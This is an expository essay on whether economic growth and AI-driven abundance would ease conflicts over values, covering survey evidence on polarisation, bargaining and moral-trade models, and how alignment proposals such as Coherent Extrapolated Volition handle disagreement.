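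Zero-sum beliefs can also outlast the conditions that made them accurate. Under slavery, enslavers gained at the expense of the people they enslaved. Today, Black Americans with enslaved ancestors tend to see the world as more zero-sum than other Black Americans do. The same is true of people of any race who grew up in counties where slavery was more common in 1860, compared with those who grew up elsewhere. Later discrimination probably accounts for part of this, but the persistence of these beliefs over 160 years suggests that prosperity might take generations to change them.

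Chinoy and colleagues also did not measure conflict itself. Someone who stops believing that the rich took their money from others may stop resenting the rich and start resenting taxes. *A New Old Macroeconomics of Social Cohesion* (Gangl and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that growth makes people friendlier. It used surveys from 32 countries over four decades and found that rising prosperity increased people's trust in each other, usually by more than rising inequality reduced it.

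### Values as a luxury good

In economics, a luxury good is one on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) argue in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior* that voters treat their values similarly, giving them more weight as they get richer. If they are right, growth could make conflicts over values more prominent even if nobody's values change.

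The model in Enke, Polborn and Wu's 2023 draft of the article describes how satisfied a voter is with a government's policies. In simplified notation, this is

*U* = (1 − *s*) × *M* + *s* × *V*

*M* is material satisfaction, which depends on the voter's income and on how closely economic policy suits someone at their place in the income distribution. *V* rises as policy gets closer to the voter's values. The weight *s* lies between 0 and 1, and the central assumption is that it rises with income.

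In a made-up example, a voter's material interests and values each favour either the Republicans (+1) or the Democrats (−1). The weight on values is 0.4 for poor voters and 0.6 for rich ones. Everyone's income then grows in the same proportion, which raises the weight on values by 0.2 for both groups. Relative incomes stay the same, so material interests don't change.

| Voter | Material interests | Values | Score before growth | Score after growth |
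|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor moral conservative | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Rich moral liberal | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Rich moral conservative | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Poor moral liberal | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Before the growth, the poor conservative and the rich liberal both lean towards the Democrats, the first for financial reasons and the second because of their values. Afterwards, they lean towards opposite parties. The gap between the poor conservative and the rich conservative shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8. In this model, growth moves political conflict away from class and towards values, and total conflict may rise or fall.

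Enke and colleagues' assumption concerns only how much weight people give their values relative to money when the two conflict. They stress that it does not mean poor people have weaker or less extreme values. A poor voter may oppose abortion as fervently as a rich one and still choose the party that promises cheaper medicine.

Diminishing marginal utility doesn't guarantee that *s* rises with income. An extra dollar matters less to rich people, but economic policy also affects more of their dollars. A 10% tax costs $3,000 on an income of $30,000 and $30,000 on an income of $300,000. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, these two effects cancel exactly, and the tax hurts both people equally. The material stakes shrink as people get richer only if satisfaction rises more slowly than the logarithm. Assadi's argument that wealth will make people easier to bargain with relies on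 this assumption, which would also make people care less about fights over money and leave values with more influence over how they vote.

### What richer voters care about

To test whether richer people give social issues more weight, Enke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 Americans, including about 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans. Participants gave their opinions on five social issues, such as abortion and immigration, and five economic ones, such as health care and the minimum wage. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would influence their vote. People in the highest income group (at least $150,000) gave each social issue 1.1 points more than people in the lowest (under $10,000), a 13% increase from 8.4 points.

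The poorest group gave social issues about 42 points in total, and the richest gave them 47.5. The direction supports the theory, but the richest group had at least fifteen times the income and gave social issues only 5.5 more points out of 100. Even that group gave more points to economic issues. People may also misjudge what influences their vote.

The economists ran a second test on voting data from a long-running American election study covering 1988 to 2020 and a separate 2016 sample that had completed the moral foundations questionnaire. In both, higher income was much more strongly associated with voting Republican among moral conservatives than among moral liberals. Among the most liberal quarter of the 2016 sample, richer people were slightly less likely to vote Republican. This is hard to explain if everyone gives values the same weight, because more money should then push every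 voter towards the party of lower taxes.

The model also predicts who votes against their own material interests. Rich moral liberals were over 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican, though popular accounts of American politics often focus on the poor conservatives. The difference remained after the economists accounted for the Democrats' overall lead in their samples.

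The theory explains less well how American politics changed. Rich liberals got richer as they moved to the Democrats, but the poor conservatives who moved to the Republicans mostly did not. An earlier version, Enke, Polborn and Wu's *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization*, suggests that changes in the parties can explain the poor conservatives' move. If rich voters' priorities push the parties apart on social issues, poor conservatives see a bigger moral difference between the parties and may switch even if they give values the same weight as before.

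### Postmaterialism and its critics

The idea is older than this model. Starting in the 1970s, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up with enough to eat and little fear of violence turn from "materialist" concerns, such as wages and order, to "postmaterialist" ones, such as free expression and identity. He drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people pursue self-expression only after meeting their basic needs. Decades of answers to the World Values Survey broadly fit this pattern.

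Unlike the luxury-goods model, Inglehart's theory also predicts that security changes which values people hold, making them more tolerant and less attached to tradition. If so, conflict over values might increase while a society is changing and subside once nearly everyone has changed. If growth only gives existing values more weight, it provides no reason to expect the conflict to end.

In *The culture war is a symptom* (2026), the economics writer Maia Mindel rejects the view that politics has become postmaterial. She attributes Americans' gloom about a strong economy to high prices and interest rates, whereas commentators often blamed partisanship and hostile news coverage. She also points to Virginia, where Republicans built their 2025 campaign for governor around transgender rights although voters disliked their position by 13 points. She cites polling in which Trump's approval depended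 much more on the economy and health care than on his association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

These are good reasons to doubt that cultural issues decide many elections, but people can still disagree about issues that don't decide their votes. Voters who choose between candidates based on the price of food may be just as divided over abortion as they were before. If material hardship does contribute to cultural conflict, relieving it should reduce that conflict, so Mindel's view is the more hopeful one about abundance. Her argument also fits the survey by Enke and colleagues better than one might expect, since participants at every income level gave most of their points to economic issues.

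### Divisions inside rich and poor countries

Inglehart and most of his followers studied how average values change. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, asked instead whether people within a country disagree more or less as it gets richer. He used World Values Survey data on five subjects and measured polarisation by the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers. The analysis covered 245 to 339 national surveys, depending on the subject.

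Poor countries were more polarised on four of the five subjects. The table gives Rigoli's estimates of the change in the spread of answers associated with a tenfold increase in income per person, as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

| Subject | What the questions covered | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs | −5% |
| Immigration | How strict policy should be | −4% |
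| Left and right | Where people place themselves | −4% |
| Economics | Inequality, state ownership, the role of government | −1% |
| Personal choices | Abortion, divorce, homosexuality, suicide | +4% |

The overall pattern gives some support to the view that growth reduces conflict. The question about gender is explicitly about who should get work when jobs are scarce. But rich countries are more divided over how people should live, and more goods seem least likely to settle that kind of disagreement.

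Rigoli explains the exception with a theory that Inglehart developed with Pippa Norris. At first nearly everyone is conservative about personal choices, and social pressure keeps doubters quiet. As a country modernises, liberals become as numerous as conservatives, the pressure weakens, and division peaks. Eventually most people are liberal, and the pressure falls on conservatives instead. On abortion and divorce, rich countries would be near the peak and poor countries still at the start. On women's right to work, rich countries have mostly passed the peak, and poor ones are in the middle.

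Some of this rise and fall is arithmetic and would happen without any social pressure. If 10% of people accept divorce and 90% reject it, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 0.3. It rises to 0.5 when the country is evenly split, and returns to 0.3 when 90% accept divorce. Any change of majority opinion has to pass through a period of division. The present division in rich countries may therefore be temporary, but opinion could also stop changing and leave a country evenly split for a very long time.

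The theory doesn't fit the other three subjects, and Rigoli offers a different explanation for the greater polarisation of poor countries. Most of these countries are modernising quickly, so people who grew up in a traditional village live alongside people with new ideas about how to organise society. If so, the division comes from rapid change rather than from poverty itself, and a sudden jump in wealth could divide a rich country in the same way.

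Education divides people over different subjects as countries get richer. In poor countries, educated people favour free markets much more than uneducated people do, but are only slightly more liberal on personal choices. In rich countries, the gap over markets is less than half as large, and the gap over personal choices is three times as large. However, high and low earners disagree somewhat more over economic policy in rich countries, which is surprising if wealth makes people care less about money. Sex, age, education and income together account for less than a tenth of the variation in people's answers, so most disagreement is between people who are similar in these respects.

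The evidence is limited because Rigoli relied on a single question for three of the five subjects, and because a wide spread of opinions isn't the same as hostility.

### Growing differences between countries

Comparisons between countries are less hopeful. A 2024 analysis of World Values Survey data from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 found that national values had moved further apart on 27 of 40 measures. The variation between countries rose by 141% in how far people accept homosexuality and by 42% in how many want children to learn obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

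Over the same period, countries with similar incomes consistently held similar values. One could read the two findings together as good news. If values depend on income, they diverged because some countries are much richer than others, and they would converge if everyone became rich.

Income per person grew at about the same rate in Hong Kong and Canada, from roughly $25,000 in 2000 to $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more tolerant as they grew richer, as Inglehart would predict, but the gap between them widened by half, which unequal growth can't explain. Hong Kong may just be about twenty years behind Canada, since its latest figure is close to Canada's in 2000. Its values may also be developing differently, and its return to Chinese rule in 1997 makes it an unusual case.

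The wider data give some support to the second possibility. Among European countries, the richer ones had values further from the world's average, but there was no clear relationship in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, with the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubling in strength over the period. Countries with similar religions share values even when their incomes differ. Wealth seems to give people more freedom to develop their own values, and the values they develop seem to depend partly on the tradition they start from. If so, universal wealth may not bring universal agreement. But the divergence slowed in the later surveys, and a few decades may be too short to tell whether the differences are permanent or agreement is only delayed.

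Different values also don't have to cause conflict. Australians and Pakistanis can raise their children differently without interfering with each other. The analysis found no general trend in disagreement within countries, where people have to live under the same laws.

### Whether wealth or inequality divides people

Growth often makes some people much richer than others, so a society may become more divided because of how it shares its wealth. In *Increasingly polarized?*, Márquez Romo, Bienstman and Gangl (2025) separated the effects of prosperity and inequality on how much conflict people saw between social classes in 26 advanced economies between 1987 and 2019. Rising prosperity did not reduce perceived conflict once they accounted for inequality. Rising inequality increased it in every group except the upper middle class.

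Research on trust by Gangl and colleagues suggests something similar. They found signs of a "tunnel effect", which the economist Albert Hirschman named after drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers are pleased at first because they expect their own turn soon, but they become angry if their lane stays still. Sharing the gains of growth therefore matters more for trust as a society becomes richer.

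In Rigoli's estimates, more unequal countries were more polarised over economics and between left and right, even at the same level of income. But inequality had no detectable relationship with division over abortion, divorce and other personal choices. A richer world that shared its wealth evenly would therefore probably have fewer disputes about money and class, but the available evidence gives little reason to expect fewer disputes about how to live.

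South Korea shows how much conflict can remain, or develop, after extraordinary growth. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Koreans deeply divided along political lines* describes a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which 90% of South Koreans saw strong conflict between supporters of different parties. The share was the same among Americans, but the median across the 17 advanced economies surveyed was 50%. South Koreans also still worry about money. China Daily's *S. Koreans see conservative-liberal conflict as most serious* (2025) reports an official survey in which 77.5% named conflict between conservatives and liberals, and 74.8% named conflict between rich and poor.

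These are perceptions, and they can change quickly. Pew Research Center's *Most across 19 countries see strong partisan conflicts in their society* (2022) again put South Korea and the United States at the top. But the share who called the conflict "very strong" had fallen since 2021, by 9 points in South Korea and 13 in the United States. The Asia Business Daily's *Nine Out of Ten Koreans See Conservative-Progressive Conflict as Serious* reported that over 70% of people still said they were willing to talk to those who disagreed with them. The large differences among rich countries suggest that parties, institutions and history influence political conflict at least as much as wealth does.

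### Causes, and the limits of past growth

The research on drought could use rainfall to isolate the effect of lost income, but nothing comparable exists for decades of growth. Growth might make people more tolerant, or tolerant societies might grow faster because they trade more freely and let women work. Schooling could also cause both growth and tolerance. Cause and effect are just as hard to separate for meritocratic views of fairness, which are also more common in rich countries. Zero-sum thinking may hold back growth, if people who expect others to resent their success don't try to get ahead.

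The study of growth in childhood is the strongest on this point, because a child's beliefs can't affect the national growth rate and the growth comes years before people answer the survey. But fast growth may coincide with peace or better schools, which could also make people less zero-sum. By contrast, Enke and colleagues describe all their tests as correlational. Their survey also compares rich and poor Americans at one time, so it can't distinguish the effect of having a lot of money from that of having more than other people. If the weight people put on values depends on absolute wealth, as their model assumes, it will rise when everyone gets richer, but if it depends on rank, general growth won't change it.

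Even if growing richer were proven to affect value conflict, the effect might be different at much higher incomes. The World Values Survey includes countries whose incomes differ by tenfold or more, so it offers some evidence about a tenfold rise. A thousandfold rise would turn an income of $50,000 a year into $50 million. Some very rich people have incomes that high today, and their spending on causes is a clue to what others might do, but no society has ever been that rich.

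Extending the existing estimates to a thousandfold rise in income gives strange results. If the rise took twenty years, the economy would have to grow by 41% a year. By the estimate of Chinoy and colleagues, children who grew up in that economy would score about 0.15 lower on zero-sum thinking than children in a stagnant one, so the average might fall from around 0.5 to 0.35. Many people would still believe that others can only get rich at their expense, even though everybody had become a thousand times richer. In the survey by Enke and colleagues, each social issue gained 0.38 points for every unit of log income. A thousandfold rise would add about 13 points across the five issues, taking their total from 45 to 58. Voters with $50 million a year would still give 42 points out of 100 to issues such as the minimum wage and the cost of health care.

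## Proposals for sharing a far richer future among rival values

Past growth is a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold rise in income, so writers who plan for a future made rich by AI have mostly reasoned from assumptions about what people want. They ask whether very rich rivals would gain more by sharing or by fighting. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, and on whether they care only about their own part of the world or about all of it.

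### Fighting when there is more to lose

Rich neighbours are more tempting to rob, but a rich robber values the loot less because of diminishing marginal utility. In *Growth and Civil War* (2023), which Assadi quotes, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal.

In a simple model of how this could work, two parties each have wealth *w*. They can share, with each keeping what it has, or fight with even odds. The winner of a fight ends up with 2*w* − 1 and the loser with 1. Suppose satisfaction is the natural logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Sharing then gives each party ln(*w*), while fighting gives an average of ½ ln(2*w* − 1), because ln(1) is zero.

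| Wealth of each party | Satisfaction from sharing | Average satisfaction from fighting | Smallest share of the total that beats fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.80 | 2.2% |

The last column illustrates Assadi's point that wealth makes people willing to accept a wider range of bargains. At a wealth of 10, each party would rather fight than accept less than 22% of the total. At 1,000, it would settle for a little over 2%. The wider range makes agreement easier to reach, but it also lets a tough negotiator push the other side down to a very small share.

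If the parties instead have linear preferences, so that twice the wealth is always twice as good, fighting gives an average of ½(2*w* − 1) + ½. This equals *w*, the same as sharing, at any level of wealth. Diminishing returns would then give the parties no reason for peace, though the damage done by fighting still would.

Even with logarithmic satisfaction, the result depends on how much the loser loses. In the table, defeat leaves a party with one unit however rich it was, so richer parties lose more. If the loser could instead count on keeping a tenth of the total, fighting would reduce each party's satisfaction by 0.51 units on average at any level of wealth, so greater wealth would do nothing to discourage war.

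### Dividing a thousandfold gain

The engineer Eric Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, applied similar reasoning to wealth that doesn't exist yet. The title refers to futures nearly everyone would strongly prefer. Drexler imagines two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, and compares 50% growth with thousandfold growth.

Suppose two parties each start with half a unit. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, much less than before. But if the total grows to 1,000, a party that gets only 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, taking all 1,000 units instead of half would raise a party's satisfaction by only 0.69, while the growth itself, shared equally, raises it by 6.91.

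A party that tries to take everything also risks losing its share of the gains in the resulting conflict. If a failed attempt leaves it with its original half unit, a 10% chance of failure is enough to make equal sharing the better choice after thousandfold growth. After growth of 50%, the chance of failure would have to be above 63%. A party with linear preferences would gamble on the thousandfold gain unless failure was more likely than success.

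This works only if people expect the growth while they are still deciding whether to fight. Drexler thought in 2018 that governments would not seriously discuss growth on this scale. He therefore proposed that people outside official negotiations draft agreements in advance, so that governments would have something to adopt once AI made the prospect obvious. In his 2024 essay *Paretotopian goal alignment*, he again argues that the prospect of far more resources can reduce greed and conflict even when dividing them is zero-sum.

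Wealth doesn't solve two problems that can stop rivals from making a deal that would benefit both. Assadi, drawing on the work of James Fearon, gives the example of two countries that agree the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and the second country can't be sure that the first won't demand more later. The other problem is that countries hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their resolve, so they may not agree on the odds.

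Technology might help enforce agreements between rivals. Assadi discusses treaties that require each side to deposit money it would lose by cheating, and robots that former enemies build together to enforce an agreement. But a programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it could be to trust such a machine. Contestants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked honest but let a country cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept.

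### What people would do with a fortune

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that as people grow tired of spending on themselves, they have more to spend on anything they don't grow tired of. They note that selfish spending usually has steeply diminishing returns, while the value people place on doing good may rise almost in proportion to what they spend on it. A very rich person with even a weak wish to do good could therefore end up spending most of their money on it.

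A footnote in MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, gives the general form of such preferences. With made-up numbers, a person's satisfaction might be

*U* = ln(*c*) + *g*/100,000

Here *c* is the number of dollars the person spends on themselves and *g* is the number they give to a cause. One more dollar of private spending adds about 1/*c*, which shrinks as *c* grows, while one more dollar for the cause always adds 1/100,000. The person therefore spends the first $100,000 on themselves and gives the rest to the cause. Someone with $50,000 gives nothing, someone with $200,000 gives half, and someone with $10 million gives 99%.

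The cause doesn't have to be a good one, or even a moral one. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who might want to own galaxies as collector's items, build ever more shrines to themselves, or live for 2,000 blissful years instead of 1,000. Others might be devoted to an ideology. Competition could also make linear preferences more common. Assadi describes a future in which space settlers who use all their resources to copy themselves and claim more territory gradually displace those who want anything else.

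Suppose two people with these preferences support opposite causes. Becoming richer could bring them into conflict even if their values don't change. With $50,000 each, they spend nothing on the causes and have little reason to clash, but with $10 million each, they both have $9.9 million to spend on defeating the other.

They would also have less reason to avoid a fight than the purely selfish parties in the first model. If the loser is left with a single dollar, sharing beats fighting by 5.3 units of satisfaction, whether each party has $10 million or $1 billion. This advantage comes entirely from the fear of personal ruin. If the loser could be sure of keeping $100,000 to live on, sharing and fighting would be equally good. A guaranteed income, which would prevent much conflict over necessities, could therefore make people more willing to risk a fight over a cause.

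Today's billionaires don't behave as the formula predicts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion in total. A 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that. In general, richer people don't give a noticeably larger share of their money to charity.

The 6% figure probably understates billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. MacAskill suggests that giving may account for 20 to 50% of what they spend, although their private spending is hard to measure. Some may also be saving to give more later. Still, billionaires have more than they could plausibly need, and most of their money isn't going to charity. Their giving is therefore weak evidence that abundance would make people mainly altruistic. It is weaker evidence about whether people would fight over causes, since money saved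 now could later fund a political campaign.

### Rank and new scarcities

Positional goods would stay scarce however rich everyone became. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival, and only one of the two can have more.

Drexler suggests that growth could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. Billionaires would build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This would satisfy people who want to keep their position and people who just want a spacecraft, but not those who want to overtake the people above them.

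Some critics of the promise of abundance argue that people want scarcity and conflict, and that when one good becomes plentiful, people will start fighting over another. People in rich countries now treat washing machines and internet access as basic requirements, though both would once have been impossible luxuries.

That example shows that people's wants grow, but not that conflict grows with them. Factories can make a washing machine for everyone. A new want leads to lasting conflict only if it is for something nobody can make more of, such as first place or a particular piece of land. Past growth doesn't suggest that the amount of conflict stays fixed either, since people in rich countries are less divided on several major subjects than people in poor ones. And if people do enjoy conflict, they may be content with contests that do little harm. The loser of a chess tournament can still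 eat well, and may do better at something else.

### When agreement on health and money is no longer enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect today's agreement on the importance of health and money to weaken once both are plentiful, because people will then pursue the different things they wanted health and money for. They compare hedonists, who think a life goes well when it is pleasant, with people who think it goes well when you get what you want. Today both groups would build hospitals, because illness causes pain and stops people from doing what they want.

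With far more advanced technology, hedonists and people who care about satisfying wishes might recommend very different lives. Hedonists might try to create constant bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other group could see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. The disagreement already exists, but it has little practical effect while there are still diseases that both groups want to cure.

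People also conform because they depend on others. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so outward conformity can eventually change what people believe. But a community that could supply all its own needs and defend itself would have less reason to conform.

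Advanced AI could correct many factual mistakes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why people might still disagree. One is that people start from different moral intuitions and disagree about how to revise them. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet.

People may also not want to follow an argument wherever it leads. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and people could use AI advisers the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You would probably still buy it even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you would find no good reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's.

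Even if moral facts exist, they would not guarantee agreement either. People might find them so strange that they refused to act on them, or avoid learning them for fear of what they would have to give up. If there are no moral facts, there is no common answer to discover.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that today's agreement may not last, comparing moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws them towards the same place. If some moral arguments are much better than others, people who think for longer may end up closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a very high standard by asking whether people would agree on how to achieve most of the value the future could hold. People could live together peacefully with much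 less agreement.

### How moral trade works

People who never agree can still make what the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trades. If one person cares a lot about recycling and another cares a lot about litter, the first can stop dropping litter in return for the second starting to recycle. Each thinks the world is better as a result.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to space. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a small group of utilitarians wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians lose only one galaxy out of a vast number.

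Groups that want the same places can still benefit from trade if one wants resources sooner than the other or is more willing to accept risk. They can also share resources if a single use serves both. For example, a group that values pleasure and a group that values wisdom could create a society of people who are very happy and very wise.

Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) describes a harder case, in which two groups want opposite things for the same animals. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. The groups are racing to build the first AI powerful enough to decide the matter, and each has an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to each group and defeat is worth nothing, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

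The two sides can do better by agreeing to remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Some of every species would remain, and robots could replace some of the rest. Tomasik supposes this outcome is worth about 60 to each side. The gain comes from letting each group meet its most important concerns first.

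The terms of a deal depend on each side's power. Tomasik also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. He uses a standard bargaining rule, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The welfarists get about 34 instead of the 20 they could expect from fighting, and the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80. The deal is still no fairer than the balance of power it started from. The animals have no power, so they benefit only as far as someone with power cares about them.

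Trade offers less when both sides have linear preferences. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, a guaranteed half of all resources is worth as much to each as an even chance of getting everything. They can still gain from trade if they need different materials. But a side that values each additional unit of resources more than the last may prefer to gamble. If an agent values a giant brain by the square of its size, half of the available matter would give it a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all the matter would be worth half. Tomasik thinks such agents would be rare.

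Groups with similar values can also have less to gain from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two groups that both care about worship but serve different gods. Both want the same resources, but each wants them for a purpose that is worthless to the other. Either group could probably make a better deal with environmentalists, who want something else.

Moral trade is uncommon today, even where it looks easy. In 2008, Ord suggested that opposing charities in the gun control and abortion debates could each take the same amount of money out of their campaigns and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation doing this. He suggests that each side may think its own campaigns are more effective, or that people may donate partly to show which side they are on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make deals much easier to find and enforce.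 That would help with distrust and the effort of negotiating, but not with people who value the struggle itself. It also would not persuade people to sell what they hold sacred, though some might give it up if the other side made a similar sacrifice.

### Caring about what happens everywhere

Dividing the galaxies works when each group cares mainly about what it can do with its own share. But many moral views also concern what others do with theirs. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong still objects when it happens far away, so moving the slaves to another galaxy would not be a compromise.

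Suppose that two groups divide 100 galaxies equally, and the second group does something in all of its galaxies that the first finds abhorrent. The first group gains one point for each galaxy it controls and loses three for each galaxy the second group controls. The division gives the first group 50 − 150 = −100 points, so it would rather that nobody had settled the galaxies. A bigger universe would make this worse, since dividing 1,000 galaxies the same way would give the first group −1,000 points.

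Trade can still help if the second group doesn't care much about the practice. Suppose giving it up would reduce the value of each of the second group's galaxies by 5%. The first group could offer three galaxies in return for a complete ban. The second group would then have 53 galaxies worth 0.95 each, or 50.35 points instead of 50. The first group would have 47 points instead of −100.

If the practice accounts for 90% of what the second group values, no such deal is possible. Even all 100 galaxies would be worth only 10 points to it without the practice. The practice might be a religious duty, or a way of life that one side considers the highest good and the other an atrocity. More wealth can't settle this kind of conflict, because the first group wants the second group to live differently and isn't seeking more resources for itself.

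Many concerns about distant places may be easier to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that most people in the future may care little about the welfare of digital minds. If treating those minds well costs little, a minority that cares a great deal could pay for it. Tomasik similarly suggests that people who object to computer programs that suffer as they learn could give up some stars and planets if others agree to use slightly more expensive programs that don't suffer.

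### Threats, bans and concentrated power

People who care about what happens everywhere are also easier to blackmail. In the 100-galaxy example, suppose the second group has no interest in the abhorrent practice but threatens to adopt it unless the first group hands over galaxies. The first group would be better off giving up all 50 of its galaxies and ending with zero points than letting the second group carry out the threat and ending with −100. A group that cared only about its own galaxies would lose nothing if the threat were carried out.

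MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats one of the main dangers for a future that depends on bargaining. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, but Alice's threat leaves Bob worse off whether or not he gives in. If some people carry out their threats, they could cause exactly what others most want to prevent. On views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, even a few such cases could outweigh much of the good in the future.

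Laws against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would agree to them or that they would last. People who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose such laws. It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. In the earlier trade, the second group agreed to give up something it really wanted to do, whereas in the blackmail case it wants to do the same thing only because the first group will pay to stop it. Anyone enforcing the law would have to know which motive the second group had.

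Political power can prevent trade altogether, since a majority might ban something that matters little to most people but a great deal to a minority. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods that money can buy. But only a ban would satisfy people who think a practice is wrong wherever it happens, and a rule that always protected minorities from bans would also protect slaveholders.

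If only a few people hold power, most views have nobody to bargain for them, and a single ruler has no need to trade with anyone. A group that controls even a small share of resources can often trade for what it cares about most, especially if nobody else wants it much, but a group with nothing has to rely on others' generosity.

MacAskill still thinks that bargaining between groups that partly disagree is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible. He estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10% of the value it could have had. His estimate is low because he thinks the best futures are very hard to reach, and that falling slightly short in one respect can lose most of their value. People with more modest hopes have better prospects. Someone who mainly wants a safe and comfortable life for everyone on Earth would need only a tiny fraction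 of the resources in space.

The timing of a bargain could matter as much as its terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who negotiate before they are rich might be mostly satisfied by goods they would soon have enough of. Once they have those goods, they may care mainly about causes that can always use more resources, and be much harder to satisfy. This is a reason to agree early, as Drexler also recommends. But people who agree early would be settling the future before they had thought much about what they want from it, and their descendants might be unable to change the terms.

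## How AI alignment targets treat disagreement

AI developers already have to decide what their systems should do when people want incompatible things. Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on whether doctors may help terminally ill adults end their lives. Ruth, a voter who leans towards no, asks an AI system how she should vote.

Ruth's question involves facts, scarcity and values. She expects relatives would press frail people to die, a prediction that evidence from other countries could support or undermine. She also worries that some patients would choose death because they can't get a hospice place, a problem money could solve. And she suspects it is wrong to end an innocent life even at the person's request. Many of her neighbours disagree, and more money or evidence wouldn't necessarily change that.

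Alignment targets differ in which of these sources of conflict they remove and in what they do with the rest.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together for longer.

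Yudkowsky explains the idea through Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's decision, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would treat factual disagreement the same way, counting Ruth as a supporter of the law if she opposes it only because of a mistaken prediction.

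The proposal also removes some conflicts over values, but only where someone's wishes conflict with their own values. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. This reasoning wouldn't exclude the same wish in someone who had thought about their hatred and stood by it.

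Where idealised wishes still conflict, the AI does less. It acts only on wishes that "cohere", and Yudkowsky stresses that this isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%. He gives no formula, but a made-up score can illustrate the idea by multiplying the percentage of people who hold a wish by its strength and by how settled it is, from 0 to 1. If 60% want something with a strength of 2 and are half settled, they score 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. If 10% oppose it with a strength of 6 and are fully settled, they score 10 × 6 × 1 = 60, so the AI has no mandate to act.

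Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where humanity's future wishes depend on decisions people haven't made yet, he thinks the AI should leave the options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to work out, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

If idealised voters remained split over assisted dying, the AI would leave the decision to them. The extra weight on prevention wouldn't break the tie, because opponents want to stop doctors from killing patients and supporters want to stop the law from forcing people to die slowly in pain. Leaving the matter alone would still favour one side, since it keeps the country's existing law.

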